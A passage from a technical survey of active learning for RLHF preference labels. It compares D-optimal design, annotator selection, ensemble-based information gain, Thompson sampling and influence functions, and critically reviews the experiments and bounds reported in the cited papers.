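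Finding the best batch exactly would require comparing an enormous number of subsets. Shen and colleagues instead start with the information in the whole pool. For each pair, they calculate how much the determinant would fall if that pair had slightly less weight, then select the pairs with the largest effect. Using the logarithm of the determinant, a pair's score is p(1 − p)φᵀM⁻¹φ, where M is now the information in the whole pool.

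This shortcut is fast, but it compares each pair with the pool rather than with the batch chosen so far, so it can select two near-duplicates. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels. If it uses the same shortcut on a pool of 20,000 pairs, a few thousand earlier labels will change the scores only slightly.

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on prompts from HH-RLHF, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, and the rule selected between 125 and 1,000 of 20,000 candidate pairs. Public reward models labelled the selected pairs. They tested the trained model on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well its ranking matched the labelling model's and how good its top choice was.

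Both D-optimal versions did better than the other rules and varied less between runs. The other rules included the smallest-margin rule (which uses only p), an unweighted determinant (which uses only φ), and the largest-margin rule. All the rules shared the same features and pools, so this is good evidence that using the two factors together works better than using either alone. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the largest-margin rule kept comparing extreme points with many others, while the D-optimal rule chose varied pairs and often compared several points with a common one.

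The D-optimal rules performed better with smaller batches. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes, so frequent updates are practical. They would take much more compute if each one required retraining a full language model.

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons across prompts, where the annotator judges whether one response suits its prompt better than another suits a different prompt. This made every rule more efficient in most cases, and helped the smallest-margin rule most. The labelling models could make these comparisons easily because they score every response on a single scale. People may find it hard to judge, for example, whether a poem suits its prompt better than a recipe suits a different one. Cross-prompt comparisons are also unsuitable for standard DPO, because the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt.

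### Choosing annotators as well as pairs

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both the pairs and who should judge them. They give every annotator a reliability factor b for each topic, so that the probability of choosing the first response is p = σ(bΔ). An annotator with b = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high b almost always chooses the response with the higher reward. The information in a comparison becomes b²p(1 − p)φφᵀ, and the method picks the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant of the total information matrix.

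Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. On pair D, where the margin is 2, the factor b²p(1 − p) is 0.105 for an annotator with b = 1 but only 0.071 for a more reliable one with b = 2. This is because the more reliable annotator's answer is almost certain in advance, while the other's occasional mistakes help to show how large the margin is. On pair C, where the margin is 0.5, the more reliable annotator gives over three times as much information.

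The theorem does not support their inference that people from outside the law could add valuable insights on legal questions. In their model, all annotators share the same underlying rewards, so a less reliable annotator makes more random mistakes but doesn't offer a different perspective. The result also assumes that the developer wants to know the size of the margin. If only the ranking matters, the more reliable annotator is the obvious choice.

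### Keeping or dropping the weight

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) leave out the factor p(1 − p) and maximise the determinant of the unweighted matrix. This matrix does not depend on the current rewards, so a developer can plan every comparison before collecting any labels and send them all to annotators at once. Leaving out the factor loses little when all margins are small, because the weights are then nearly equal. Mukherjee and colleagues apply this design to lists of responses as well as pairs.

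Liu and colleagues object that leaving out the weight amounts to treating preferences as linear in the reward, so the design need not be optimal for Bradley–Terry data. They compared the two kinds of design in a simulation with five parameters, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels. They also used PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people, from which they took 42,306 pairs. On PRISM, they trained a linear reward on features from Gemma-7B with 5,000 labels and used it to choose among two to four responses per prompt. The table gives the error in the simulated parameters, with pairs chosen one at a time, and the average human rating of the chosen PRISM responses:

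| Choice of pairs | Choice of annotators | Simulation error | PRISM, batches of 50 | PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| APO | Random | 1.99 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Unweighted design | Random | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Weighted design | Random | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Random | By information | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Weighted design | By information | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |

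In the simulation, the weight clearly helps. On PRISM, the weighted design with random annotators did worse than random selection at both batch sizes. It helped when the method also chose the annotators, adding 0.4 points at the smaller batch size and 0.7 at the larger.

Two features of the PRISM experiment may have hurt the weighted design. The reward has 3,072 parameters and the budget was 5,000 labels, so the values of p used in the weights were probably inaccurate for much of the run. Liu and colleagues also filled each batch with the top-scoring combinations without updating M after each choice, which makes near-duplicates more likely. Shen and colleagues' shortcut has a similar weakness, but they had only 64 features to learn about. The methods that chose annotators also had an advantage, because Liu and colleagues first estimated every reliability factor from preference data and then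 treated the estimates as known. A developer without earlier labels from the same annotators would have to pay for some.

### APO and the case against random prompts

In APO, Das et al. apply the weight to earlier pairs but not to the candidate. The score is √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), so in the example APO picks pair D, even though D's label is easier to predict than C's. In their experiments, Das et al. also drop the weight from M to save computation, which makes the rule the same as ActiveDPO's score applied to fixed features.

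The proof for APO bounds the suboptimality gap, which is the reward lost by following the learned reward model on the worst prompt in the dataset. With a linear reward, known features and bounded weights, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T labels. It also grows with √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). If margins can reach 5, √κ is about 12, and if they can reach 10, it is about 150.

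They also prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a gap that does not shrink. Their proof uses N prompts with two responses each, where φ is (1, 0) for all but one prompt and (−½, √3/2) for the odd one. Under the true weights, the first response is better by the same margin for every prompt. If random sampling misses the odd prompt and the first response wins every comparison, the fitted model puts all its weight on the first feature and ranks the odd prompt's responses in the wrong order. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this outcome has a probability of at least 90%, and the lost reward is 9.2.

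The example shows a real risk with rare kinds of prompt. However, the learned model is right on the other 9,999 prompts, and the result looks so bad because the suboptimality gap measures only the worst prompt. The proof also doesn't show that a developer has to choose pairs adaptively, using earlier labels to decide what to ask next. The odd prompt's φ is known from the start, so an unweighted design computed in advance would include it.

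Das et al. compared APO with random selection in two experiments. The first used GPT-2 on film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. The second used Gemma-2B on dialogues from HH-RLHF, and APO again gave a more accurate reward model. In both experiments, the final language model won about 60% of comparisons. For the dialogues, Das et al. built a training set on which they expected random sampling to do badly: more than half the pairs were near-ties and only an eighth had large reward differences. This makes the comparison less representative of an ordinary pool. APO's poor results on PRISM suggest that its advantage does not carry over to every dataset.

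### Planning all the labels in advance

Scheid and colleagues choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. Their method, ODPO, uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation procedure, to compute what fraction of the label budget each pair should receive. Annotators then provide all the labels, including several for some pairs, and the developer fits the reward once. Scheid and colleagues consider this more realistic than adaptive selection, which waits for an annotator's answer before choosing each new pair.

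With d features and T labels, they prove that the expected loss on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√T, ignoring logarithms. They also construct problems on which every method, adaptive or not, loses at least a constant times d/√T. So using earlier labels to choose later pairs cannot improve the worst-case rate.

The two bounds match only in how they change with d and T. The constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower, a ratio of nearly 18,000. With 64 features, the upper bound falls below 2, the largest loss the paper's assumptions allow, only after more than ten million labels. The result suggests that the design scales well, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many labels to collect. Scheid and colleagues also show that no method is guaranteed to succeed if prompts arrive one at a time in an unfavourable order and the developer must choose a pair from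 each on arrival. The guarantee therefore depends on having the whole pool from the start.

Liu and colleagues' main guarantee is that, as the number of labels grows without limit, the variance of their estimates approaches that of the best possible D-optimal design, the one a developer who already knew the true rewards would choose. The proof assumes a fixed set of pairs, so annotators have to judge the same pairs repeatedly. Liu and colleagues also show that the loss of a cautious policy, which maximises the lowest reward consistent with the data, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor.

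### D-optimal design for DPO

The information formula also holds for DPO, with p and φ computed from the implicit rewards. Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the design computationally practical by treating the DPO objective as linear in the language model's last layer. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, they bound the worst-case error in the estimated margins and use an equivalent form of the rule that avoids computing determinants.

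Linearity is a stronger assumption here than for a reward model. With its lower layers frozen, a reward model's output is exactly linear in the last layer's weights. A language model's last layer produces a score for every possible next token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The softmax divides by a total that depends on the preceding text. Once the two responses diverge, their totals differ and do not cancel in the margin.

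At the start of DPO, p is 0.5 for every pair, so the weighted and unweighted designs rank the pool identically, and both avoid the cold-start problem. Their rankings may stay similar for some time. The trained pair in the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.37, has a weight of 0.242, compared with 0.25 at a tie. The choice between them therefore matters less in DPO than in reward modelling, at least until the implicit margins grow.

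### Near-ties and the number of labels needed

D-optimal design is meant to estimate every parameter precisely, but a developer may only need to know which response in each pair is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* bases its rules on that goal. Each margin has a confidence interval, whose width depends on φᵀM⁻¹φ. The ranking is settled if the interval excludes zero and in doubt if it includes zero, regardless of its width, but D- and G-optimal designs are based only on the widths.

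The paper's design objective divides the labels among pairs so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(φᵀM⁻¹φ) / |Δ*|,

where Δ* is the true margin. A pair close to a tie has a small denominator, so it needs a narrow interval. Nobody knows Δ*, so the algorithm works in rounds. It begins with a G-optimal sample to get rough estimates. In each later round, it computes a new allocation from the current estimates, collects labels, and drops the pairs whose margins are clearly far from zero, using a threshold that halves each time.

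Choosing pairs based on earlier labels invalidates the confidence intervals the proof uses. The algorithm therefore ends by having annotators relabel all the pairs from the main rounds, and it fits the final model only to these new labels.

With high probability, the final model ranks every pair correctly. The main term in the number of labels required is the square of the ratio above for the best allocation, multiplied by logarithmic factors. This term depends on the pool, so the bound is low when most pairs are easy to rank. The paper also proves a lower bound for any method that reliably ranks every pair. The main term matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant, which is about 1.2 if true margins stay below 2 and about 19 if they can reach 5.

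The other terms in the bound are much less favourable. With 64 features, the formula for the initial sample gives more than five million labels, before a logarithmic factor increases that number. The experiments use a simplified version that starts with five labels per feature.

A second rule is easier to use. It selects the pair with the highest value of

width − |Δ|,

where Δ is the current margin and the width is the distance from the margin to either end of its interval. This is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. If the width in the running example is √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), the scores are −0.08 for A, −2.05 for B, 1.51 for C and 0.10 for pair D. The rule picks C, as D-optimal design does. Pair A is the closest to a tie but gets a negative score, because its interval is even narrower than its margin. The smallest-margin rule would have chosen it.

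The paper gives an example of how many labels this can save. There are d pairs, each depending on a different parameter, and the true margins are all 1 except one, which is a small number ε. A G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

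However, half of those 200 labels go to a pair on which annotators favour one response only 52.5% of the time. Ranking that pair wrongly would reduce the reward by 0.1 units. The greedy rule is much better if every ranking matters equally, but a developer who wants a model to give good answers might reasonably choose not to label that pair. As a pair's true margin approaches zero, the number of labels needed to rank the pair grows without limit, and the paper assumes no exact ties. It does not settle how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained with it.

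### Experiments with the greedy rule

The main experiment used the human labels in HH-RLHF, with a linear reward on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings and batches of 50. On average over 50 runs, the greedy rule ranked held-out pairs more accurately than random selection, the smallest-margin rule, APO, D-optimal design and a rule that takes the first pair in a shuffled list that is uncertain enough. D-optimal design improved quickly and then levelled off, while the smallest-margin rule started slowly and nearly caught up.

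The paper attributes this to D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects, but the paper's own formula calculates p(1 − p) from parameters fitted to those labels. A better explanation is that the two rules are designed for different aims. Once the parameters are roughly right, further accuracy depends mostly on pairs whose reward difference is near zero, but D-optimal design continues to choose other pairs to label.

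In a second test, each reward model chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives with both judges. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The full algorithm was tested only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. The smallest-margin rule did worst because it concentrated labels on 40 hard pairs that shared one direction and yielded too little information about the rest. The full algorithm settled the most rankings at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, but the test counted a ranking as settled when its interval excluded zero, which is what the algorithm is designed to achieve. Even 10,048 labels is about 100 per pair, far more than any developer would buy.

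### When the current estimates are wrong

The weight p(1 − p) should come from annotators' true probabilities, but every weighted rule has to use the model's current predictions. If annotators value politeness as much as completeness, C's label is easier to predict than it would be under the current p, and the real gain from labeling C is 0.25 instead of 0.67. The gain from pair D falls from 0.38 to 0.07. C is still the best choice, so using the current predictions does no harm in this case.

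Overconfidence is more damaging, as it is for expected gradient length. If the model is 99% sure of a pair on which annotators are evenly split, it underestimates the information in the label by a factor of 25, and the pair will probably never be selected. In a correctly specified linear model, labels on other pairs eventually correct the shared weights. Until then, an unweighted design is safer.

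Using only the last layer can make the rule miss useful comparisons for a different reason. If two responses have the same last-layer features, φ is zero and the rule assigns the comparison no value, even if people would strongly prefer one response. Training the lower layers on that label might teach the model to tell the responses apart. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs informative embeddings and suggest that it works because the embeddings are already close to linear in reward.

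In a simulation with a mildly nonlinear reward, Liu and colleagues' weighted design still had a lower error than the unweighted one (0.66 against 0.86 with random annotators), but the model had only five parameters. On real text, they kept the language model frozen, as did Shen and colleagues and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. If the frozen features omit something people care about, more labels will make the estimated weights more precise without making the reward model correct. For networks that train in full, Liu and colleagues propose replacing the feature difference with the gradient of the margin, which would give p(1 − p)φφᵀ in its general form, but they offer no guarantee for it.

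## Choosing pairs on which plausible reward models disagree

A prediction near 50% may mean that people really are split or that the model lacks data, and the smallest-margin rule cannot tell which.

To find out whether more labels would reduce the uncertainty about a pair, a developer can train several reward models that all fit the existing labels and compare their predictions. If people are evenly split on a kind of pair and the labels already show this, every model predicts about 50%. If the labels don't show which response people prefer, some models favour the first response and others the second. Uncertainty that more labels would remove is called reducible, or epistemic. Uncertainty that remains because annotators disagree or answer inconsistently is called irreducible, or aleatoric.

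### Information gain

The entropy of a prediction p measures how uncertain the label is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and H reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at p = 0.5. For a set of equally plausible reward models, the information gain from labelling a pair is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which model was right, so the difference is the reducible part.

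Suppose two reward models are equally likely to be right. If both give the first response a 50% chance of winning, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their entropies are both 0.69 nats, so the gain is zero. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's entropy is only 0.33 nats, and the gain is 0.37 nats. If the first response wins, the probability that the first model is right rises from 50% to 90%.

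In the running example, suppose that earlier labels have fixed the completeness weight at 1 but say little about politeness, so that politeness weights of −1, 0 and 1 are equally plausible:

| Pair | p, weight −1 | p, weight 0 | p, weight 1 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

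The rule picks C. The smallest-margin rule would pick A, but A's label is hard to predict under all three models, so learning it would provide almost no evidence about which of them is right.

### How disagreement relates to the parameters

When the models differ only slightly, the formula simplifies. The entropy curve bends downwards, and its second derivative at p is −1/(p(1 − p)), so the gain is approximately the variance of the predictions divided by 2p(1 − p). A small change in the margin changes the prediction by p(1 − p) times as much, so the variance of the predictions is about [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the margin. Putting these together,

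information gain ≈ ½ p(1 − p) Var(Δ).

For two models that predict 55% and 45%, the approximation and the exact formula both give 0.005 nats. For predictions of 90% and 10%, the approximation gives 0.60 nats instead of the exact 0.37, because it leaves out the limit on how much one yes-or-no answer can reveal.

In a linear model, the margins vary only because the weights do. If the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian with covariance M⁻¹, Var(Δ) is φᵀM⁻¹φ, and the gain is about ½p(1 − p)φᵀM⁻¹φ. For small uncertainty, this matches the information gain behind D-optimal design. A rule based on disagreement therefore estimates how much a label would reveal about the parameters without computing gradients, but it needs several sets of rewards instead of one.

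Some methods instead rank pairs by the variance of the predicted preference. This variance has a factor of (p(1 − p))², so it favours near-ties more strongly than information gain does. If a tie and a pair with p = 0.9 have the same small variance in their margins, the tie has 2.8 times the information gain and 7.7 times the variance in predicted preference.

### Where the plausible models come from

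Most methods use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Training many full language models would take a lot of compute, so *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) instead computes each response's embedding with a frozen copy of Gemini Nano and trains ten small networks, or heads, to turn the embedding into a reward. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 heads to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which increases its size by well under 5%.

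The heads can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose that none of the labelled pairs differed in politeness and that every head started with a politeness weight of zero. Training would leave that weight at zero, so the heads would agree about C and D, and the rule would assign no value to the pairs for which the existing labels provide the least information. Giving the heads different starting weights avoids this if training preserves the differences that the labels do not contradict. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalise each head for moving away from its own starting weights. Asghari and colleagues add a random network to each head and never train it, so the heads' rewards become similar only where training on the labels makes them similar.

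This also solves the cold-start problem. Before any labels arrive, the heads are random functions of the embedding, so they tend to disagree about responses whose embeddings differ. The rule therefore starts by choosing dissimilar responses, much as ActiveDPO does in its first round. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt was to classify a comment as positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the untrained heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

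All the heads share the same embedding, so giving them different random starting points cannot make up for anything the embedding is missing. Asghari and colleagues leave modelling uncertainty deeper in the network for future work.

Dwaracherla and colleagues did check whether the disagreement was meaningful. After 40,000 labels, the ten heads predicted individual labels about as well as a single reward model, but were much better at predicting several labels jointly. This is because an ensemble's predictions can account for two labels depending on the same unknown, whereas a single model treats the labels as independent. The result shows that the heads had captured some real uncertainty, but it doesn't show how often all ten were wrong in the same way.

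### Redundant batches

Information gain is defined for one label at a time, but annotators usually label pairs in batches. For the pair on which two models predict 90% and 10%, the first label gives 0.37 nats, but a second label on an identical pair adds only 0.15, because the first is already strong evidence about which model is right. Scoring the pairs separately would assign 0.37 to both. Computing the joint gain exactly requires considering every possible combination of answers, which is impractical for a batch of hundreds.

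In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested the plain information-gain rule, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The pool had about 92,000 pairs but only about 14,000 different prompts, and BALD sometimes chose the same prompt more than ten times in one batch. It did no better than random selection on Reddit posts. Melo and colleagues report that Gleave and Irving (2022) also found no benefit from BALD, using an ensemble of fully trained reward models.

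Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for unusual prompts. A round goes as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of small networks on the labels so far, using embeddings from a frozen language model.
2. Compute the information gain for every pair in the pool.
3. For every prompt, compute a bonus that is high if the prompt has few close neighbours in the pool and few of those neighbours are already in the training set.
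4. Choose the pair with the highest weighted sum of gain and bonus, update the bonuses, and repeat until the batch has 320 pairs.
5. Collect the labels and train the ensemble again from scratch.

The bonus, like ActiveDPO's design matrix, does not depend on the labels, so it can change within a batch, while the information gain stays fixed until the next round. As the method uses up the unusual prompts, the choice of pairs depends less on the bonus and more on the information gain.

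BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human preferences equally well on new Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text absent from the pool. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on all 92,858. The saving on Reddit posts stayed between 31% and 33% when the embeddings came from language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. BAL-PM also beat three methods that reduce redundancy by randomly sampling pairs in proportion to some function of their information gain.

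This is stronger evidence than most of the simulated experiments because it uses real human labels, but the saving may be smaller in other settings. The pool averaged more than six pairs per prompt, which gave an unusually large advantage to a method that avoids repeated prompts. A developer who generates one pair per prompt would have fewer duplicates to avoid. Melo and colleagues also used a separate set of 33,083 labelled pairs to tune the method and decide when to stop training. The budget excludes those labels, although they outnumber the 24,000 that BAL-PM selected.

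They measured the probability the reward model gave to people's actual choices, but did not use the model to train a language model. They cite earlier work and a toy simulation, in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1, to argue that better predictions lead to better responses.

Removing either part of the score made the results worse, so diversity alone does not explain the gain. Results were also much worse when they replaced information gain with the entropy of the average prediction, which includes irreducible uncertainty. They attribute the difference to noisy labels, since annotators in this kind of work typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. This is direct evidence for separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty. However, this entropy is always at least as large as information gain, so if they kept the weight on the bonus unchanged, prompt diversity may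 also have had less influence in this version.

The bonus can favour outliers. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are scattered across the embedding space. The bonus also does not depend on the responses, so two pairs from the same prompt count as equally redundant whether their responses are similar or different.

### Disagreement about poor responses

A label can settle a disagreement between reward models and still be useless. Suppose every reward model ranks two responses to a prompt far below the best one, but the models disagree about which of the two is worse. Labeling this pair may yield high information gain, but the label would not change which response the language model should give.

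Dwaracherla and colleagues compared two ways of using an ensemble to choose pairs. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses. The infomax rule selected the two responses whose predicted preference varied most across the ensemble's heads. Double Thompson sampling picked a head at random and selected the response it scored highest, then kept drawing heads until one scored a different response highest. If 30 draws produced no second response, it selected one at random. Apart from this fallback, a response can be selected only if at least one head scores it highest, so two poor responses are unlikely to reach an annotator.

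A larger model, Gemini Pro, trained on human preferences from the Anthropic data, simulated the human labeler. Its labels were deliberately noisy, so two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. They then used the simulator to compare each pick with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

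Double Thompson sampling needed only about 3,000 labels to match the result that random pairs reached with 30,000. It also did much better than the best rule based on a single reward model, which tended to choose two responses with high predicted rewards. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept choosing pairs for the information they would provide, whether or not that information helped to identify good responses.

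The tenfold reduction in labels depends partly on the set-up. The reward model was tested on finding the best of 100 responses, and double Thompson sampling concentrates labels on the responses most likely to be the best. The random baseline used pairs of ordinary responses, which reveal little about the differences among the best ones. Training also used only the latest 3,200 labels, so by the time the random baseline had collected 30,000, most of them were no longer in use. It might have needed fewer labels if it had trained on all of them. Gemini Nano itself never changed, so the experiment measures how quickly a reward model learns and doesn't show how quickly a language model would improve.

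Later work extends the idea to language models that train as labels arrive. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) combines Thompson sampling with an ensemble-like reward model and reports better use of labels than existing methods in fully online experiments. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing methods based on optimism, which favour responses whose reward might be high, can explore inefficiently. It proposes targeting uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Its guarantee covers a simplified problem without prompts.

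### A tenfold saving and its baseline

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, makes the largest claim. Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. For each prompt, the current model wrote sixteen responses, and the selection rule, again infomax, chose the pair whose predicted preference varied most across the 100 heads. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the results. After every 64 labels, they updated both the reward model and the language model.

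With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched what Asghari and colleagues call offline RLHF with 200,000. But the two methods differ in much more than how they select pairs. The offline method collects all its responses from the original language model, trains a reward model on them once, and then trains the language model. The new method generates fresh responses as the language model improves. It also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevents the collapse in performance that they saw in earlier online methods.

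Their online RLHF is a fairer baseline for the selection rule, because it has the same update schedule and added constant but chooses at random which two of the sixteen responses to label. Infomax does better in their plot of this comparison, but they do not state how many labels it saves. They also say that online learning and exploration each bring large gains. The tenfold figure therefore describes the whole training system, and only part of it comes from choosing pairs.

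Their abstract also projects that one million labels would match a billion collected offline, a thousandfold saving. To get this figure, they fitted a curve with two free parameters to each method's results and extrapolated it, in the offline case to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. They also assumed that both methods would eventually win every comparison, so the projection leaves out any lasting limit on what either could learn.

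Infomax worked here even though it lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. One plausible reason is that the candidates came from a language model that was itself improving. When most of the sixteen responses are reasonable, fewer labels go to deciding which of two bad ones is worse. Double Thompson sampling might have done even better, but Asghari and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

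### Uncertainty in a different model

All of these ensembles measure uncertainty in a reward model. Resolving that uncertainty helps the language model only indirectly, through later training on the rewards. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* for measuring uncertainty in the model that makes the decisions rather than in a proxy. They train with DPO, so the model making the decisions is the language model itself.

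Mehta and colleagues use dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. Running the same text through the network several times, with different parts switched off, gives a range of probabilities for each token without training several models. They use these ranges to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response would beat one from the original model. A prompt's score is the highest upper bound among its candidate responses minus the highest lower bound. A high score means that the quality of the best response is uncertain, and uncertainty about clearly poor responses does not affect the score. For each selected prompt, annotators compare the response with the highest upper bound to a randomly chosen candidate.

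Dropout saves computing, but its estimates have two weaknesses. The added layer is near the end of the network, so every pass uses the same earlier layers and repeats any mistakes in them. The fraction of the layer that is switched off also stays the same as labels accumulate, so the range of outputs narrows only if training happens to make the output less sensitive to the missing parts.

Mehta and colleagues compared the method with random selection using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, in eight combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged most of the results. The method generally did better, especially late in training, and they claim gains of over 13%. They acknowledge that the results were noisy and that they lacked the resources for many repeated runs. The method trained on responses chosen for their high upper bounds, whereas the baseline chose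 both responses at random, so some of the gain may come from training on more promising responses instead of more uncertain prompts. They also prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T labels, but the proof covers a version that uses a classical statistical model instead of dropout in a language model.

Asghari and colleagues took the opposite view of separate reward models. When they updated the language model directly from preferences, as DPO does, even their best version was not competitive with online training through a reward model. Their reward model starts from the same network as the language model and trains on responses the language model has just written, so it remains closely connected to the language model and is a better proxy than an ensemble built on an unrelated model.

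The risk is clearer when the disagreement comes from other language models. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of human labels among people with different preferences. One of its baselines aligns a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but selects comparisons on which three other language models disagree. If those three all predict a 90% chance that one response is preferred while the Qwen model predicts 50%, their disagreement is zero, although the Qwen model may learn a lot from the label.

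Ding and colleagues' own rule includes the Qwen model's prediction. It estimates the expected squared error as (p − q̂)² + q̂(1 − q̂), where p is the Qwen model's prediction and q̂ is the average of the other three. It then adjusts for whose preferences most need better labels. In the case above, the estimated error is 0.25, but it would also be 0.25 if all four models predicted 50%, because the second term counts irreducible uncertainty. This suits their purpose of replacing unreliable AI-generated labels with people's actual answers, but it is less suitable for learning a general reward from as few labels as possible.

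## Choosing pairs by their effect on a target outcome

Gradient length, coverage and information gain all describe how a label would change a model's parameters or the uncertainty about them. Developers care about the trained model's behavior, which a large parameter change can leave unchanged or make worse.

Pair B's unexpected label causes the largest update of the four examples, but it doesn't change which response scores highest. While politeness has a weight of zero, every positive completeness weight ranks responses in the same order, so a system that shows users the highest-scoring response would make the same choices as before.

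A large update can also do harm if it follows a mistaken label.

A developer can avoid both problems by choosing a target, such as the loss on a separate set of labelled pairs, and estimating how much each new label would improve it.

### The effect of one training step

Write v for the gradient of the target loss with respect to the parameters. A training step of size η on one pair changes the parameters by −η(p − Y)φ, so to a first approximation it changes the target loss by

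−η(p − Y) v·φ.

A negative value is an improvement. If v·φ is zero, neither label affects the target, however long φ is.

Like the signed gradient, this effect averages to zero under the model's own prediction, so a developer cannot use this average to choose pairs before seeing their labels. The developer can instead use a prediction q̂ from another source, which gives an expected change of −η(p − q̂)v·φ. OGC-DPO uses such a prediction, though without a target. Alternatively, the developer can ignore the sign and use the effect's average absolute size, which is 2p(1 − p)|v·φ| per unit of step size.

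Suppose that only the completeness weight affects the target, with v = (1, 0):

| Pair | Expected gradient length | Average absolute effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| C | 0.969 | 0.235 |
| D | 0.594 | 0.420 |

The choice moves from C to D, because C's gradient is long mainly in the direction of politeness, which no longer counts.

The absolute effect doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower the target loss. With this v, raising the completeness weight raises the target loss. If the annotator prefers D's first response, which has an 88% probability under the model, the target loss rises by 0.24 per unit of step size. If the annotator prefers the second response, the loss falls by 1.76 per unit.

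The direction v can come from an outside prediction. Suppose the target is the average loss on many new labels for the same four pairs, given by annotators who value politeness as much as completeness. Then v is about (−0.09, −0.20). If q̂ matches those annotators' true frequencies, the expected fall in the target loss is 0.135 for C, 0.059 for D, 0.001 for A and zero for B, so C again ranks first. However, a developer who could predict the frequencies this accurately would have little need for the labels.

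### Influence functions

The one-step formula omits the effect of the data the model has already trained on, which may counteract the change. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, include this effect.

Suppose training has converged, so that the gradients of the existing losses cancel. A new pair adds a gradient of (p − Y)φ, and the parameters shift by some small amount δ until the gradients cancel again. Let H be the Hessian of the total training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. The shift changes the existing gradient by Hδ, so Hδ = −(p − Y)φ. Solving for δ and multiplying by v gives the change in the target loss:

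−(p − Y) vᵀH⁻¹φ.

For a linear reward with a small squared penalty on the weights, H is the information matrix M from D-optimal design, so its inverse again gives less weight to directions that earlier labels have covered.

Nobody can invert H directly for a large language model. Zhang and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix, which reduces the calculation to the one-step formula. Other methods approximate the inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest earlier application had involved 300 million.

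### Finding bad labels in existing data

Most work on influence functions for preference data starts with pairs that annotators have already judged. Because the label Y is known, a pair's effect on the target outcome has a definite sign, and a developer can look for labels that make the model worse.

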